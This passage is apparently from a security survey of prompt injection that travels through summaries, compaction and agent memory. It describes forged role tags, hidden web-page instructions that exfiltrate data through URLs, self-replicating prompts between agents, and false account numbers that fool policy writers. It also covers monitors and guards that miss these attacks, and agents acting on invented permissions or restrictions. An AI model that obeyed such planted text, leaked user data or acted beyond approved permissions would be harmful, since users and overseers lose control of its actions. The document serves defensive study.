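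The simpler repair is to escape the labels in tool output before flattening. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce the attack to the level he measured for unlabelled text, which was 6% for pi, but he did not run the attack on a repaired harness. Keeping the roles typed removes the labels altogether, and four of the nine products already do this. Dabirsiaghi reported the defect to the developers of the other five.

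The second repair checks the finished summary. The harness still has every real user message in memory, so ordinary code can compare those messages with each claim that the summary credits to the user. If a claim is closer to the untrusted text than to any user message by more than a set margin, the code keeps it in the summary but relabels it as unattributed, so it no longer carries the user's authority.

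| Margin | False attributions caught | Legitimate claims relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 9% |
| 0.15 (recommended) | 77% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 56% | 0% |

A stricter version accepted only claims that matched a user message word for word. It relabelled 72% to 100% of the legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. The recommended version still lets through 23% of the false attributions. Dabirsiaghi wrote all the test attacks before he built the check, and he expects that an attacker who imitated the user's wording could often evade it. The 324 legitimate claims came from only four sessions, so the 2% may also differ in other sessions.

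The check complements constraint pinning, which keeps real rules in the context but does not remove false ones.

### Authorisers that read the user's request

Codex keeps each message labelled with its role when it summarises, and Dabirsiaghi's attack failed against it. But when Codex compacts locally, it inserts the summary into the conversation as a user message, and so does Claude Code. Fei and colleagues saw this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the two products. Any program that treats the latest user message as the user's own words can therefore attribute the summary to the user.

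A request-derived authoriser is a program that works out which tool calls the user's request justifies and blocks all others. In Progent, for example, a language model turns the request into a policy, a list of permitted tools with limits on their arguments. The policy might allow one payment to one account. Because Progent derives the policy before the agent reads any documents, an instruction hidden in a document can't change it.

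Progent normally derives one policy per session, but that suits only short sessions. When Fei and colleagues kept the first policy in force, agents completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request had its own policy. They therefore tested Progent with a new policy for every request. After a compaction, Progent derives the next policy from the summary.

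In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because answering the question doesn't require one. The conversation is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. From this summary, Progent derives a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

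The position of a summary matters as well as its content. When Fei and colleagues put the summaries where the user's message would go, the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking runs. When they supplied the same summaries as tool results, this happened in none of 28 runs.

Newer summarisers detect many planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's account or address in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219. Policies derived from the marked summaries seldom included the account or address. Fei and colleagues therefore tried an attack that contained no instruction.

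#### The rent payment

The rent test has four steps:

1. The user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The agent reads the notice, in which the attacker has stated a different account number as plain information.
3. The harness compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

The user has named the payee, so the correct policy is clear. The table shows how often the policy would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

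| Text used to derive the policy | GPT-4o wrote the policy | GPT-5.5 wrote the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| User's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The summaries were mostly accurate. They recorded the account from the notice next to the one from the user, usually without marking it as suspicious, and the policy writer treated both as information from the user. When the notice contained an instruction instead, the summaries marked it as suspicious, and no policy for the rent payment allowed the attacker's account.

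An agent may not make a payment even if its policy allows it. When Fei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini continue as the agent under policies derived from the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

### The limit on judging by text alone

A better summariser could try to solve this by marking false account numbers too. Fei and colleagues prove that its success would depend on how much forged records differ from real ones.

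Let t be all the text that the summariser and the authoriser receive, including one record with an account number, such as the rent notice. P_L is the probability distribution of t when a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A is the distribution when the attacker wrote it. For a system π that works only from this text, let p_L(π) be the probability that it allows a payment to the account in a legitimate record, and p_A(π) the probability that it does so for a forged one. A useful system has a high p_L and a low p_A. The theorem limits the gap between them:

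p_L(π) − p_A(π) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

The proof rests on the fact that the system must treat the same text in the same way, whoever wrote it. Let g(t) be the probability that the system allows the payment after reading t. Then

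p_L(π) − p_A(π) = Σₜ [P_L(t) − P_A(t)] g(t)

Since g(t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when g(t) is 1 for every text that is more likely to be legitimate and 0 for every other text. This maximum is the total variation distance. A system given both distributions could reach it, so the bound can't be tightened.

If the distance is 0.1 and the system allows 95% of payments to accounts in legitimate notices, it must allow at least 85% of payments to accounts in forged ones. If the attacker copies the format of real notices and chooses an equally plausible account number, and nothing else in t depends on who wrote the notice, then P_A = P_L and the distance is 0. The system then allows payments to accounts in forged and real notices at the same rate. Planted instructions are easier to catch because real rent notices don't contain instructions for an AI agent.

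The theorem also helps with a disagreement about where the fault lies. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists among language models' weaknesses that they can't reliably tell which source a piece of text came from. Dabirsiaghi argues that in flattening harnesses the fault is in the code, which discards that information before the model reads anything. His tests support him on forged user messages, but typed roles only separate the user from the tools. A genuine notice and a forged one arrive through the same tool with the same role, so repairing the harness doesn't help the model tell them apart.

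### The witnessed-request gate

The channel of tagged user messages that keeps out impersonated operators also protects a payee that the user has named. Fei and colleagues call it a witnessed-request gate. The agent works from the summary, while the authoriser receives only what the user wrote. The gate works in three steps:

1. The tag on each user message is a short code, called a witness, which the harness computes with a secret key from the message's exact text, its origin, its number in the sequence and the session it belongs to. Developers can also have the harness issue witnesses for the output of tools they trust.
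2. At compaction, trusted code copies every witnessed message word for word into an ordered list and computes a second code for the whole list. The harness may summarise everything else for the agent.
3. Before the authoriser derives a policy, the gate checks every code and confirms that the list contains all the messages witnessed so far. It then passes on only those messages. If any check fails, the authoriser permits no tool calls for that request.

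The witnesses exclude forged messages, and the code for the list prevents an attacker from repeating or reordering real ones. The count reveals a missing message, such as a later cancellation. An attacker can still make the gate block the agent, but cannot change what a policy allows.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 attacked runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection.

| Policy derived from | Agent works from | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
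|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's latest message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages without a summary | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

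No attacker's action succeeded through the gate while the agent was reading a summary. The one success in the fifth row also occurred without compaction, so the summary did not cause it.

Moving the summary to a tool result, without a gate, did almost as well in this test. That simpler change falls short in the rent test, where the user's latest message is a request to pay the rent that doesn't repeat the account number. A policy derived from that message alone never restricted the recipient. The gate also passes on the earlier message with the landlord's account. With the gate, the agent tried to pay the attacker 34 times in 80 runs, and the policy blocked every attempt.

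The researchers also attacked the gate in eight ways, and no attacker's text reached the policy writer. Checking the codes took less than half a millisecond per request. However, the tests used replayed benchmark sessions, mostly with GPT-4o mini as the agent, and nobody has yet reported results from a product that includes the gate.

OpenAI introduced a simpler form of this separation in Codex. Its reviewer, Guardian, compares risky tool calls with what the user authorised, and since 15 October 2026 it has attributed summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries to state that the user wanted the attacker paid. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none. Fei and colleagues also built a filter on the same principle, which passes on every user message that isn't marked as a summary. The filter matched the gate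 while the messages stayed inside one running program, but it failed when the harness reloaded them from a file that the agent could edit, because an attacker could use the agent to insert copies of old messages. The gate rejected these copies.

#### When the user leaves the choice to a document

The gate protects only values that the user has stated. If the user asks the agent to pay the rent to whatever account the notice gives, the account number doesn't appear in any witnessed message. A policy derived from those messages can either omit the account, which blocks the genuine payment too, or allow any recipient, which also lets the attacker be paid. Witnesses don't help because neither a genuine notice nor a forged notice has a witness, so the text-only bound applies again.

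The harness would need proof of the document's source, such as a digital signature on the tool's output. Some agent designs track the origin of every value for this reason. Users can also defeat the gate by accident, because it treats text they paste into a message as their own.

### Summaries that carry over into later sessions

Some products keep summaries of past sessions so that the agent remembers the user. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates an attack on this kind of memory in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When memory is switched on, a model summarises each session as it ends, and the service inserts the summary into the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep the summaries for up to 365 days.

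Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. It used Amazon's default prompts, which place the conversation between opening and closing tags and ask the summariser for the user's goals and the assistant's actions. In the attack, someone persuades the user to give the assistant a link to a malicious page.

The page contains hidden text with a forged closing tag, followed by the attacker's instructions. To the summariser, the conversation appears to end at that tag, so the instructions look like part of its own prompt. A forged opening tag follows, then an invented exchange that repeats the instructions. As with the flattening harnesses, the weakness is that the page's author can type the marks meant to separate the page from everything else.

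The user sees nothing wrong, because the hidden text is aimed at the summariser and the assistant leaves it out of its answer. At the end of the session, the summariser stores the hidden instructions under an invented heading. When the user returns days later to book a trip, the assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of a web page it requests.

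Putting the summary in the system instructions gives the attacker more authority than a user message would. The default prompt may also help the attack, since it includes the instruction to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation". Unit 42 showed only that the attack can work and gave no success rate. It also ran the attack without Guardrails, Amazon's optional filters. Amazon replied that its filter for prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 accepts that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, but it reports no test with them turned on.

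Dash and colleagues describe compaction as one of four ways outside text can enter an agent's long-term memory. In their tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, attacks succeeded about half the time on average across all kinds. One kind repeats a claim across several documents so that the summariser treats it as important. Dabirsiaghi's agent, by contrast, stopped acting on the forged approval when he repeated it, though he used the same line four times in one conversation. Neither result justifies assuming that repetition is harmless.

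### False permissions without an attacker

Summarisers also misstate permissions when nobody is trying to deceive them. Chu (2026) measured this in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, using office and coding tasks with a hidden record of what the agent was allowed to do. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on a task, summarised it and continued from the summary. Chu then looked for statements about permissions that contradicted the record.

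| Unsupported statement in the summary | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction that did not exist | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| An approval that did not exist | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These figures are probably too low, because the readers, two copies of a Claude model, checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Their agreement with human readers was limited.

Most of the false approvals came from real events in the conversation. Of 42 that Chu traced, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as a comment that small scheduling changes needed no approval. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and then changed his mind, but the summary mentioned only the approval. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the agent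 did not rename the folder in any run.

Across two sets of such cases, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents given the full conversation took none. Chu combined these two sets only after seeing the results, and in a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The effect of false restrictions is less clear. In the test Chu planned in advance, removing them barely reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation, from 126 to 119 of 148 runs.

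Chu did reduce the false restrictions with a small change to the system prompt, which had said only that some actions need approval. The new sentence said that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On held-out tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence suits only systems where someone has written down every required approval.

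Error rates can be much higher when permissions change often. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models maintain an agent's memory through a series of approvals, amendments and withdrawals. In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a manager later narrows this to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The model updates the memory to match, and the agent orders refreshments that nobody has approved.

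The models made few such errors when they could read the whole history at once, but many more when they had only the previous memory and the newest events, as a summariser does at a second or third compaction.

| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorised requests that the agent carried out |
|---|---|
| Free text, from the whole history | 1.3% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% |
| Structured records, from the whole history | 0.8% |
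| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the whole history at every third step | 4.3% |

The rates are far higher than Chu's partly because Cerruti and colleagues wrote each forbidden request to differ from a permitted one in a single detail, while Chu counted errors across all summaries. Once a structured memory contained a false permission, the agent acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

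Rebuilding the memory from the full history helped, but the timing mattered. In a small test on purchasing tasks, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading records, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A harness that keeps the full transcript could rebuild the memory before a risky action, despite the extra computation.

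## Why a guard on the outer agent is not enough

A developer who protects only one model in a pipeline will usually choose the outer agent, because that model can call tools. A guard on the outer agent can scan the text the agent receives, check each tool call before the harness runs it, or filter the reply to the user. Norholt's customer could guard its purchasing agent in all three ways and still leave the sub-model that reads supplier pages unprotected.

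The argument for guarding the internal call separately has four premises:

1. The outer guard may never see the original input.
2. A falsified summary may contain no instruction.
3. A summary may look more trustworthy to the outer agent than its source.
4. Harm can occur inside the internal call, before the outer agent acts.

Each can be true without the others, and how far each one holds depends on the pipeline.

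### Instructions that pass from one model to the next

A guard on the purchasing agent inspects only the sub-model's short answer, so it can't check that answer against Norholt's page or detect hidden text in the page. Some outer agents also receive part of the original, such as a screenshot alongside the captions, but a text-only guard can't process the screenshot.

In ChatGPT, for example, a separate model that called itself SearchGPT read web pages, according to *HackedGPT* (November 2025), a report by the security company Tenable. Tenable concluded from experiments that SearchGPT had no access to the user's conversation or stored memories. In one test, a stored memory asked for emojis in every reply, but SearchGPT's replies contained none. A malicious page could therefore control SearchGPT without obtaining anything private from it.

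Researchers put instructions in a comment under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT, which wrote the summary, followed the comment and ended the summary with a new instruction for ChatGPT. The summary then became part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed the new instruction, apparently without recognising that SearchGPT had written it. A display bug could hide the added text from the user. The same method could make ChatGPT save a false memory, which would carry the attack into later conversations.

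An earlier advisory, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, presumes that OpenAI separated the two models to reduce the risk of injection through browsing. The advisory lists the memory attack as unpatched. By November 2025 OpenAI had worked with Tenable to fix some of the problems, but several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.

OpenAI did have a guard at the other end of the pipeline, which checked links before ChatGPT displayed them and removed those that looked unsafe. But the guard always accepted bing.com addresses, which Bing's search results use to redirect visitors to other sites. The researchers used these redirects to send private data out. A sound link check would have stopped this leak, but ChatGPT would still have followed the attacker's instruction and kept the false memory.

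SearchGPT's instruction had to pass between models only once. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied longer chains, in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. It compared two attacks. The simple one tells the reading agent to repeat a command to the next agent. The self-replicating one also tells each agent to copy the whole malicious prompt into its output. The agents ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

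When every agent could read the full message history, the self-replicating attack was generally better at spreading scams, malicious links and false content. It succeeded about 14% more often than the simple attack with GPT-4o and about three times as often with GPT-3.5. When agents received only part of the history, its success fell by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to copy the prompt broke the chain. The simple attack struggled to get past the second agent under the same conditions. But a pipeline with one summariser and one outer agent has only two models, so the simple attack may be enough.

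GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the malicious prompt, yet the attacks succeeded more often against it. GPT-3.5 often garbled the copied prompt or did nothing, whereas GPT-4o carried out the attack accurately once it accepted the prompt. Upgrading a summariser may therefore also make it better at relaying instructions.

Lee and Tiwari also tested LLM Tagging, a defence that marks each agent's reply so that the next model can tell it from the user's words. Neither LLM Tagging nor the existing defences they tried were enough alone, but combinations greatly reduced the spread.

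### Following a marker through the pipeline

If an attack fails, the final result doesn't show which model stopped it. The summariser may have dropped the instruction, or the outer agent may have received it and refused. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, separated these cases by putting a unique code in every malicious instruction and recording how far the code travelled:

- **Exposure:** a tool returns text containing the code.
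- **Storage:** an agent writes the code into shared memory.
- **Relay:** a second agent reads the code from that memory.
- **Execution:** the code appears in an outgoing message.

The study included 950 runs on five models, some without an attack. The attacker wanted the agent to send a report to an outside address while also completing the user's task. In the web relay test, one agent read a poisoned page and wrote a summary into shared memory. A second agent on the same model then read the summary and sent a report.

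| Model in both roles | Runs in which the code was stored, relayed and executed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |

Every agent that read the poisoned page received the code. The second agent acted on the code whenever the summary included it, so the outcome of every run depended on the summary. The two Claude models left the code out of all 40 summaries, although with this sample size the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. If the test had recorded only the final action, the second Claude agent might have appeared to refuse an instruction it never received.

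The code is a narrow measure, because a run would count as clean if the summariser reworded the instruction and dropped the code, or if it repeated a false load limit. The results show that the Claude models did not pass on these openly worded instructions, but not that their summaries were accurate.

#### Defences that watched the wrong channel

Wang then tested three defences, separately and together, on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. They were a second model that classified the agent's outgoing queries, markers around untrusted text, and a keyword filter on anything an agent wrote to memory. None stopped the attack in the web relay or in a simpler test with one agent and a poisoned tool result. The markers also reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate at its real task from 63% to 50%.

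According to Wang, each defence monitored a channel that the attack did not use. The classifier checked outgoing queries, but the malicious instruction arrived in an incoming result. The markers were meant for documents, but the instruction came in the response to a function call. The memory filter scanned only what agents wrote, so in a further test it could not catch attacker text that was already in memory when the session began. These defences failed even though the attacker did not try to evade them.

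This explanation fits the classifier best. Elsewhere, Wang describes the markers as surrounding tool results, which would include the poisoned one. In the web relay, the first agent wrote the instruction into memory itself, so the filter should have had a chance to catch it. Weak detection could therefore explain part of the failure. When the instructions arrived in PDFs, the same filter stopped every attack in 12 runs, while the classifier made no difference.

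Monitoring the outer agent's behaviour gave little warning. A compromised agent often sent the user's report correctly and then sent another to the attacker, so a monitor that checked only for task completion would have recorded a success. Wang also measured how far each step departed from the wording of the task, and on this measure GPT-4o-mini's attacked runs looked like clean ones until the harmful message itself. A classifier trained on such signals did about as well as guessing on attack types missing from its training data.

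Records from the whole pipeline were more useful. Wang matched words in outgoing messages with earlier tool results and memory entries, and traced all 22 compromised runs he examined to the text that caused them. He did this after the attacks, so it would help an investigator more than the user whose data had already leaked.

### False answers without an instruction

A command detector on the purchasing agent would miss Norholt's false load limit. A guard on tool calls would miss it too, because the agent is placing the kind of order its user requested.

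Even some very effective defences against injected commands have this gap. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that puts extra model calls between an agent and its tools. Before the agent uses a tool, a model lists the data it expects, its format and any logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that fits. For long texts, another call checks whether the content would make a model use a tool and, if so, removes the words responsible.

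On the AgentDojo benchmark, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on gpt-oss-120b from 26.45% to 0.53%. But Yu and colleagues point out that it would miss a false email address. If the user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and the attacker has replaced the doctor's address with their own, the false address has the right format and doesn't make the agent use an unauthorised tool. AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls, so we can infer little from the 0.53% about attacks of this kind.

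There is good evidence that a false summary can lack instructions, since neither Liu and Ming's hidden claims nor the false account in the rent test contained any. Moving a command detector from the purchasing agent to the sub-model would therefore not catch the false load limit. Guarding the internal call is better only because the original page is available there, so the guard can compare the sub-model's answer with what the page displays. A developer who doesn't give the guard the page loses that advantage.

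### Whether a summary looks more trustworthy

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present evidence that agents trust some sources more than others. They gave agents long tasks in coding, tool use and office work, put the same malicious instructions in different places the agents would read, and used scripts to check whether each attack succeeded. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in documentation files, such as READMEs or to-do lists, as when they were in code or data files.

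A documentation file normally tells a developer what to do, so an instruction looks natural there. An instruction in a summary from the agent's own pipeline might look natural too, but Guo and colleagues compared places in the agent's environment, not a page with its summary. They also found that agents differed in which places they trusted. In most failed attacks, the agent ignored the instruction without explicitly rejecting it, so a developer can't rely on the agent to report an attempted attack.

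Agents can also be more willing to follow a request when it comes from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* by asking agents, built on models available in July 2025, to run a command that installed malware. Every model ran the command when another agent requested it, even if it had refused the same command from a user or a retrieved document. However, the other agent requested the command directly, which a summariser reporting on a web page would not normally do.

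Some of Wang's results suggest the opposite. DeepSeek followed the malicious instruction in all eight runs when it came directly from a tool, but in none of the 24 runs when it came from stored memory. If DeepSeek gives less weight to text in memory than to fresh tool results, storing a summary there could reduce the attacker's influence.

Wang also ran a pilot with instructions in PDFs, using one model to write the summary and a different one to read it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, Haiku carried out the attack in two of three runs (95% confidence interval 21% to 94%). When Haiku wrote the summary and GPT-4o-mini read it, the attack failed all three times because the code never entered memory.

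Wang suggests that Haiku filters malicious text when it writes a summary but not when it reads one. Three runs are too few to establish this. In 20 other runs from the same study, Haiku read malicious instructions from memory and never carried them out, which counts against the suggestion. The source and wording of the text differed between the two sets of runs, and either could explain the different results.

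The choice of model to write the summary may matter, because some models preserve an instruction more exactly than others. GPT-4o-mini carried out the visible PDF attack in all three runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, but in none of three when it worked from its own. Wang suggests this may be because DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. This was another three-run comparison, so it justifies further tests but is not a basis for choosing a summariser.

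The premise is strongest where the harness gives the text more authority, for example by inserting a summary as a user message. *Compaction Laundering* shows how this can make a stranger's claim look like the user's approval. For other pipelines, a developer has to test whether the chosen agent trusts a summary more or less than the source.

### Harm inside the internal call

A sub-model that can only return text to the outer agent has few ways to cause direct harm. The risk is greater when it can make network requests, access private data or write directly to the user.

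Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes two such cases in Google's Gemini products, both since fixed. In Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises computer logs, an attacker could put an instruction in a log entry by sending a request to a public service. The summariser then added a phishing link to the summary it showed the user. No outer agent chose an action, so a guard on tool calls would not have helped. Google fixed this by no longer making links in log summaries clickable.

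ChatGPT had a similar weakness because it sometimes showed users SearchGPT's answer unchanged. In one of Tenable's demonstrations, a comment under a blog post made SearchGPT add a malicious link to its summary. The attack would then succeed if the user trusted the link, without any further mistake by ChatGPT.

The other Gemini case involved its browsing tool. Google already filtered Gemini's replies to stop links and images from carrying private data to other sites. Tenable found that an instruction could instead make Gemini put the user's saved information into the address of a page and then ask the tool to summarise that page. The attacker's server received the information as soon as the tool requested the page, so filtering Gemini's reply afterwards could not undo the leak.

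A guard on the outer agent could have prevented this if it had checked the address before the browsing tool ran. An outer guard is therefore not enough if it inspects only the final reply, or if it checks the outer agent's tool calls but the sub-model can make its own requests. The case for additional guards is much weaker when the sub-model has no tools, no private data and no direct route to the user.

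### Measuring what each output can do

Wu and colleagues provide a way to measure how much danger passes from one part of a pipeline to the next. They draw an agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as the captioner or the acting model, and each edge carries one component's output to another. For an output c, its adversarial influence A(c) is the tightest upper bound on the attack success rate that could follow from c, assuming the attacker manipulates no component further on. The weight of edge e is the average influence of the outputs that pass along it:

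λ(e) = E[A(c)], where c is drawn from pₑ

Here pₑ is the distribution of outputs on that edge after the attacker has manipulated the earlier components. In Wu and colleagues' tests, A(c) is 1 if the caption would lead a perfectly obedient agent to the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

In their hypothetical example, 80% of captions serve the attacker and the acting model follows half of those. The weight of the edge leaving the captioner is therefore

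0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The weight of the edge leaving the acting model is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures the protection the acting model provides. An acting model that relied more on the captions would raise only the second figure, so a developer can measure the captioner once and reuse the result with different outer agents. A guard on the outer agent lowers only the second figure and leaves the captions just as dangerous for any other component that reads them.

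### Checkers can help or harm

Many agents already have a component that reviews the acting model's work. One type, an evaluator, reviews the whole attempt when the acting model has finished. If it decides the user's goal has not been met, it writes feedback and the acting model tries again. Another type, a value function, scores several possible actions at each step so that the harness can choose the best.

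Wu and colleagues added these checkers to the GPT-4o agent with the open-weight captioner. They gave each component either a clean or a manipulated caption to control which components were under attack. The table shows how often the agent reached the attacker's goal.

| Components that received the manipulated caption | Evaluator | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Acting model, with no checker present | 31% | 31% |
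| Acting model only | 25% | 26% |
| Acting model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

With a clean caption, the evaluator could often detect that the acting model had done the wrong thing. The acting model reached the attacker's goal on its first attempt in 31% of all runs, and the evaluator accepted that result in 18% of all runs. In another 7%, the evaluator rejected the first attempt but the acting model reached the attacker's goal on its second, so the attack succeeded in 25% of runs overall.

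With the manipulated caption, the evaluator did damage in two ways. It accepted more of the attacker's results, which raised the first attempt's contribution from 18 to 21 points. It also rejected some harmless attempts and, in 6% of runs, wrote feedback that directed the acting model towards the attacker's goal. The total rose to 36%, so the agent was less safe than without the evaluator.

The value function was similarly vulnerable. It usually gave higher scores to actions that suited the user's request when the caption was clean, but a manipulated caption could make it favour the attacker's action. Attacks on the value function alone reached a success rate of 8%, because the search included actions that the acting model would seldom have chosen by itself.

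The differences from the 31% baseline are small, only 10 to 14 of the benchmark's 200 tasks, and they come from a 2024 agent. But the checkers failed because of their design, and any checker that relies on the same caption as the agent it reviews could fail the same way. A guard on the purchasing agent that reads only the sub-model's summary would have the same weakness. If the summary gives a false load limit, the guard may approve the unsafe order and even reject a safe one.

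### The case for fewer guards

One robust component early in the pipeline can protect everything after it. In the web relay, a Claude summariser kept the malicious instruction out of shared memory, so it did not matter whether the next model could resist it. A developer could put the most resistant model in that position and guard the others less heavily.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence for a single guard. Its sanitiser is a model that receives the user's task and a tool's result, removes suspicious content and passes the rest to the agent. The paper also reports tests of a minimiser, which removes unnecessary private data from the agent's requests before they reach the tool. The table gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

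| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimiser | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitiser | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

In this test, the sanitiser stopped every attack by itself. Adding the minimiser brought no measurable extra security and cut task completion by almost 16 percentage points when nobody was attacking. Yu and colleagues' parsing defence also reduced task completion without an attack, from 62% to 48% with gpt-oss-120b and from 84% to 45% with Qwen3-32B. Each extra model call also takes time and money, even on the many pages that contain no attack.

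Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that the perfect score partly reflects weak attacks in the benchmark. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the sanitiser reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%. They attribute the remaining successes largely to attack tools that the sanitiser does not flag because their behaviour or output looks harmless. A summariser's resistance can also depend on how the attack is worded. Chen found that Claude resisted one fixed instruction but not the best of six.

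This evidence is a good reason not to add guards everywhere, but it doesn't support guarding only the outer agent. The sanitiser processes each tool result before the agent reads it, which is the position recommended in the argument for separate guards. To protect a summariser in the same way, it would have to read the raw page before the summariser does. If it read only the finished summary, it could remove a relayed instruction but could not restore a recall notice that the summariser had left out.

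A single strong check on actions is another reasonable choice. If the customer mainly worries that the purchasing agent will pay a stranger, the harness can compare every payee with a fixed list of approved accounts. This check works whichever model the attacker deceived, and the attacker can't alter the list through a web page. The witnessed-request gate protected the rent payment in a similar way.

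An action check is less useful when the harmful action is one that the user normally permits. The approved-account list would allow an order for shelves that can't hold the load, because Norholt is a legitimate supplier. The list also wouldn't protect a manager who reads the false summary and orders by telephone. Before adding a guard to the internal call, a developer should ask whether a false or incomplete answer could cause serious harm without a forbidden action. If it couldn't, the guard may not be worth adding.

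### When two guards miss the same attack

Developers sometimes justify using several guards by multiplying their error rates, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if both miss exactly the same attacks, the second guard adds nothing and the combined rate stays at 10%.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. For guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors,

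P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each guard misses 10% of attacks (p₁ = p₂ = 0.1), the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. This is 1% when the correlation ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. At 0.5, the second guard still stops nearly half of the attacks that the first misses, but the combined miss rate is more than five times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two guards' miss rates.

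In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such overlaps for guards on agents' actions. Yang compared language-model judges with a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules on 560 actions that a guard should block.

| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
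| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The judges' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Both judges in that pair were Claude models, but using judges from other companies did not clearly improve the result when Yang had reliable records of which model had answered. Some actions may be hard for any language model to assess. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap came from such cases and how much from weaknesses the judges shared.

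Fixed rules shared far fewer errors with the judges, since they match patterns in the text and use no model. But on cloud-computing actions that the rules did not target, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. Yang also tested no attacker who adapted to the guards. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid their patterns and write the action so that it misleads the judges. Yang therefore concludes only that the tests detected no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, not that the errors are independent.

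The formula applies only when both guards inspect the same input. A guard on Norholt's page and a guard on the purchasing agent would inspect different text, because the summariser rewrites the page between them. The summariser may remove the phrase that would have triggered the second guard, or the fact needed to recognise a false claim. It may also weaken an attack that the first guard missed. A developer therefore can't find the combined miss rate by measuring each guard separately and multiplying the results.

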